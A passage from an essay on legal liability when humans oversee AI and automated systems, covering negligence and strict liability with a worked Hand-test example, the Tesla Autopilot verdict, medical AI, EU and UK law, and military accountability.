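A human overseer protects the developer from liability less when the overseer is its employee, because employers usually have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. Herzberg's family could therefore seek damages from Uber as well as Vasquez, and Uber settled with them. The developer is better protected when a customer, such as a driver or a hospital, buys the system and oversees it.

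Chiodo and colleagues want the law to take into account how much influence the human overseer actually had, because courts that ignore this risk making scapegoats of people who could do little to prevent the failure.

### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand test

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable no matter how careful it was, although in product cases the victim usually still has to prove a defect.

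American courts sometimes define reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The test requires a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss.

As an example, suppose a company runs 100 automated delivery vans, each with a safety driver. Every year there is a 10 per cent chance of a crash that costs $20 million, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. The company considers three precautions:

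| Precaution | Cost per year | Share of crashes prevented | Harm prevented per year | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better braking software | $600,000 | 80% | $1,600,000 | Yes |
| Monitoring drivers' attention | $300,000 | 20% | $400,000 | Yes |
| A second person in each van | $5,000,000 | 50% | $1,000,000 | No |

Whether the company must add a precaution depends on which ones it already has. Once it has the better software, the expected harm falls to $400,000, and monitoring would prevent only $80,000 of that, less than monitoring costs. If the company starts with monitoring instead, the better software would still prevent $1.28 million of harm, so the company would still be obliged to adopt it. Better design can therefore reduce the vigilance a court should expect of people, but in this example no affordable amount of vigilance excuses the poor software.

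Strict liability would lead a well-informed company to the same decision, because spending $600,000 on software would save it $1.6 million in compensation. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the remaining crashes, and a court has to work out which precautions were worthwhile. Under strict liability, the company pays for those crashes and judges for itself which precautions are worthwhile, which is an advantage when nobody else understands the system.

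Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that the Hand test fits some forms of oversight badly. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot check those findings. The burden of checking, *B*, is in effect infinite, so the doctor is not negligent for failing to do it, and the patient may have nobody to sue. The test should therefore also apply to the hospital and the developer, since they chose an arrangement that depended on an impossible check.

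Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge, argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose a developer could add a reliable warning about doubtful answers for $2 million. Without it, 500 hospitals would each have to spend $20,000 a year on extra checks, or $10 million a year in total, so the developer should bear the cost of accidents. Htin thinks developers can usually prevent AI accidents more cheaply than buyers, but offers no figures. Sometimes the buyer can do so more cheaply, as when a clinic uses heart-sound software in a noisy room and could move it to a quieter one.

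### Two proposals

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability because he fears that strict liability would burden open-source developers and tax innovation. He would make the standard of care more definite by imposing three duties:

1. A deployer, such as a hospital, must design the overseer's job around what people can do. It should show when the AI is uncertain, train staff on its failures and sometimes slow the process down, for instance by having judges write down their reasons before they see a risk score.
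2. A developer must be able to show that its system is robust. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court presumes negligence unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised standard.
3. Both must monitor the system in use, and deployers must report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a fault appears there, other developers have a duty to correct it in their own products.

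The database is the strongest part of the plan, because it would give courts an estimate of *P* and make it hard for a company to claim that a known fault was unforeseeable. The other duties rely too much on procedure. Htin recommends standards such as the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. That framework describes a process but sets no limit on how often a system may fail. A developer could document every step and still sell a system that nobody can oversee, just as the Nimrod safety case produced the paperwork without identifying the hazards.

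Some of the features Htin would require may not work either. In the heart-sound experiment, people who gave their own answer first did no better than people who saw the AI's answer first. If a court treated answering first as proof of reasonable care, it would reward companies for requiring it whether or not it helped their staff. Evidence from joint testing would be a better defence, because it would show how many errors the overseers caught.

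Tschider has less faith in existing negligence law. A victim may not be able to find out how the AI worked, may have signed away the right to sue, or may have been harmed by software that the court does not regard as a product. Tschider therefore proposes a statute that would move liability from humans in the loop to the "humans outside the loop" who design, test and manage the system. A regulator would enforce it, and injured people could also sue. The statute would deal directly with contracts that shift blame, but legislators would have to pass it, whereas judges could adopt much of Htin's scheme themselves.

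### Driver assistance in American courts

In 2024, Tschider thought that lawsuits blaming Autopilot were unlikely to succeed, and Tesla had won jury trials over Autopilot the year before. In August 2025, Tesla lost a case over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had dropped his phone and was bending to look for it when his Tesla ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025).

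The driver had admitted fault and settled separately, and Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). The driver's inattention as overseer reduced Tesla's share of the blame but did not remove it. Tesla's share of the compensation was only about $43 million, but it also faced $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. Altogether, Tesla would pay nearly twice the victims' total compensation. A penalty that large makes economic sense if the company escapes liability for many similar crashes, but is excessive if it does not.

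The victims argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on roads like that one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. The driver was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. The Chamber adds that more sensitive braking would sometimes stop a car for no reason and cause a rear-end crash.

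The point about the accelerator is serious because it casts doubt on whether better software would have changed the outcome. The point about industry custom is weaker. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners of tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings, and held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In addition, General Motors had since 2017 sold a system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways.

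The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer. In September, Tesla avoided another jury by settling a case over a fatal Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A settlement pays the family sooner but produces no public finding about what the software did wrong.

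### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so lawyers reason from cases about ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), an American appeals court let a family's claim against a hospital software maker go forward. The family argued that a confusing order-entry screen had left a patient without the continuous monitoring the surgeon intended. The surgeon's part in the mistake did not automatically protect the company from liability.

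Doctors may worry more about what a jury would think of them. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge fictional lawsuits against a radiologist, including one over missed bleeding in the brain. In that case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 50 per cent did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, 73 per cent sided with the patient.

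A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI even when it seems wrong. Rejecting a correct warning looks bad in court, while an unnecessary follow-up scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. The threat of liability may therefore make doctors more careful to check for what they missed but less willing to overrule the AI's false alarms.

### New law in Europe and Britain

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which answers part of Htin's worry about strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after that date, while older products stay under the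 1985 rules.

A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A further presumption applies to complex products when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how the AI caused the harm. The victim must also show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, a condition of the directive that Htin's description omits. A victim who can show only that an AI was involved and that something went wrong will therefore lose. Even when the presumption applies, the manufacturer can try to disprove it.

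Two other rules matter more for human oversight. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the victim, and it cannot pay the victim less because a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software misleads a doctor who should have noticed the error, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. The manufacturer can still pay less if the victim was careless. A driver who ignores the road and gets hurt could lose some or all of the compensation, but the driver's carelessness would not reduce an injured pedestrian's compensation.

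A product that breaks mandatory safety rules can count as defective without further proof. Once the oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act apply, a high-risk system that people cannot properly oversee might count as defective under that rule, but no court has decided this yet.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help a neighbourhood with too many police patrols or a family that lost welfare payments because of a faulty score. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI prove fault in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

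Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat more directly. While an authorised self-driving car drives itself, its user cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. If the car signals the user to take over, this immunity lasts until a transition period ends, and the car must give enough warning. A company must take responsibility for each type of self-driving car the government authorises, and the company and its managers can face criminal charges for hiding safety information. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays anyone the car injures and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer.

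The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no user has this immunity yet. The immunity will apply only to cars the government has authorised as self-driving. Drivers who must supervise a system like Autopilot will remain responsible for what it does, even though people are bad at this kind of supervision.

### Accountability in war

In his Modern War Institute article, Santoro accepts that moving decisions away from the soldier makes it harder to say who should answer for a wrongful strike. He proposes holding everyone in the chain accountable, but to different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish between an honest mistake, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing when they judge a soldier, and he would apply the same distinctions to the others. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed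 established protocols, and an official who bought a system without investigating it properly would be more culpable than one who evaluated it rigorously. A senior leader who authorised the system's use would also have to answer for that decision.

The scheme is fair to individuals, but it may leave nobody to punish. An engineer might overlook an unusual case, a buyer might accept a reasonable test report, and a commander might trust an approved system. Each has made at most an honest mistake, even if the combined result is a disaster. The US military disciplined 16 people after the strike on the hospital in Kunduz but charged none with a crime, and it disciplined nobody after the drone strike in Kabul.

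Santoro writes that the legal frameworks for these distinctions already exist in military justice and the law of armed conflict. Those frameworks fit soldiers better than the other people he wants to hold liable, since a court martial can try a commander but generally not an engineer at a software company. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent a subordinate's war crime, but that rule does not fit a machine's errors because a machine cannot commit a crime.

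Victims can rarely hold anyone liable in court. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that American law bars claims over wartime combat, including claims against the weapon's makers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran $61.8 million in a diplomatic settlement, but no court examined how the crew and the system had worked together.

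Secrecy makes enforcement even harder. Outsiders need the test records to tell an engineer's honest mistake from a known fault, but the military decides whether to release them, as it does with its findings on the Minab school strike. Santoro's article does not explain who would investigate when the institution under suspicion holds the evidence.

Rebecca Crootof suggested a different approach, "war torts", in 2016. A state would pay for serious harm from its autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims would not need to identify the guilty engineer, and governments would have a financial reason to buy safer weapons. But a state would first have to agree to pay and to let somebody else judge the claims, and the states that use such weapons most have shown little interest in any binding rules.

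### What liability cannot do

Liability can prevent harm only if people expect it and act beforehand. People learn little about current products from a late ruling. The Key Largo crash happened in 2019, the jury decided in 2025, and the appeal was still open in 2026. By then, Tesla had changed its software many times.

Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay. Suppose a firm worth $100 million sells a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, and could remove the risk for $5 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the firm would be negligent under the Hand test if it didn't take the precaution. But the firm can lose no more than its $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, which is less than the precaution costs.

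Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that will have to pay for an accident may insist on the precaution or charge more without it. Htin adds that insurers see many companies' accidents and can spot patterns that one firm would miss or hide. But insurers need records of past accidents to set a price, and there are none for an AI system that has never caused a disaster. American nuclear operators have to share the cost of a major accident through a pool that would provide about 16 billion dollars, and the law caps their liability at that amount. For larger disasters, a government has to require the precaution directly, as nuclear regulators do.

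Fear of lawsuits may keep useful systems off the market. The Chamber of Commerce brief calls the Tesla verdict an "innovation tax" that will lead manufacturers to leave out new safety features, but it offers no measurements to support this. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally spent more on research into new products, and that the effect reversed only where those costs were very high.

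The objection is stronger for systems that are safer than people but still cause some accidents. If driverless taxis had 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100, a strict rule would make the operator pay for many of the 18. The operator would earn nothing for preventing the other 82, except through fares from passengers who value safety. The higher cost could slow the spread of a system that saves lives.

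Lawsuits over rare injuries drove several American companies out of making childhood vaccines in the 1980s. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI would pay victims more quickly and reliably than the courts. But if every company paid in at the same rate, the company with the most dangerous system would have no more reason than the others to improve it.
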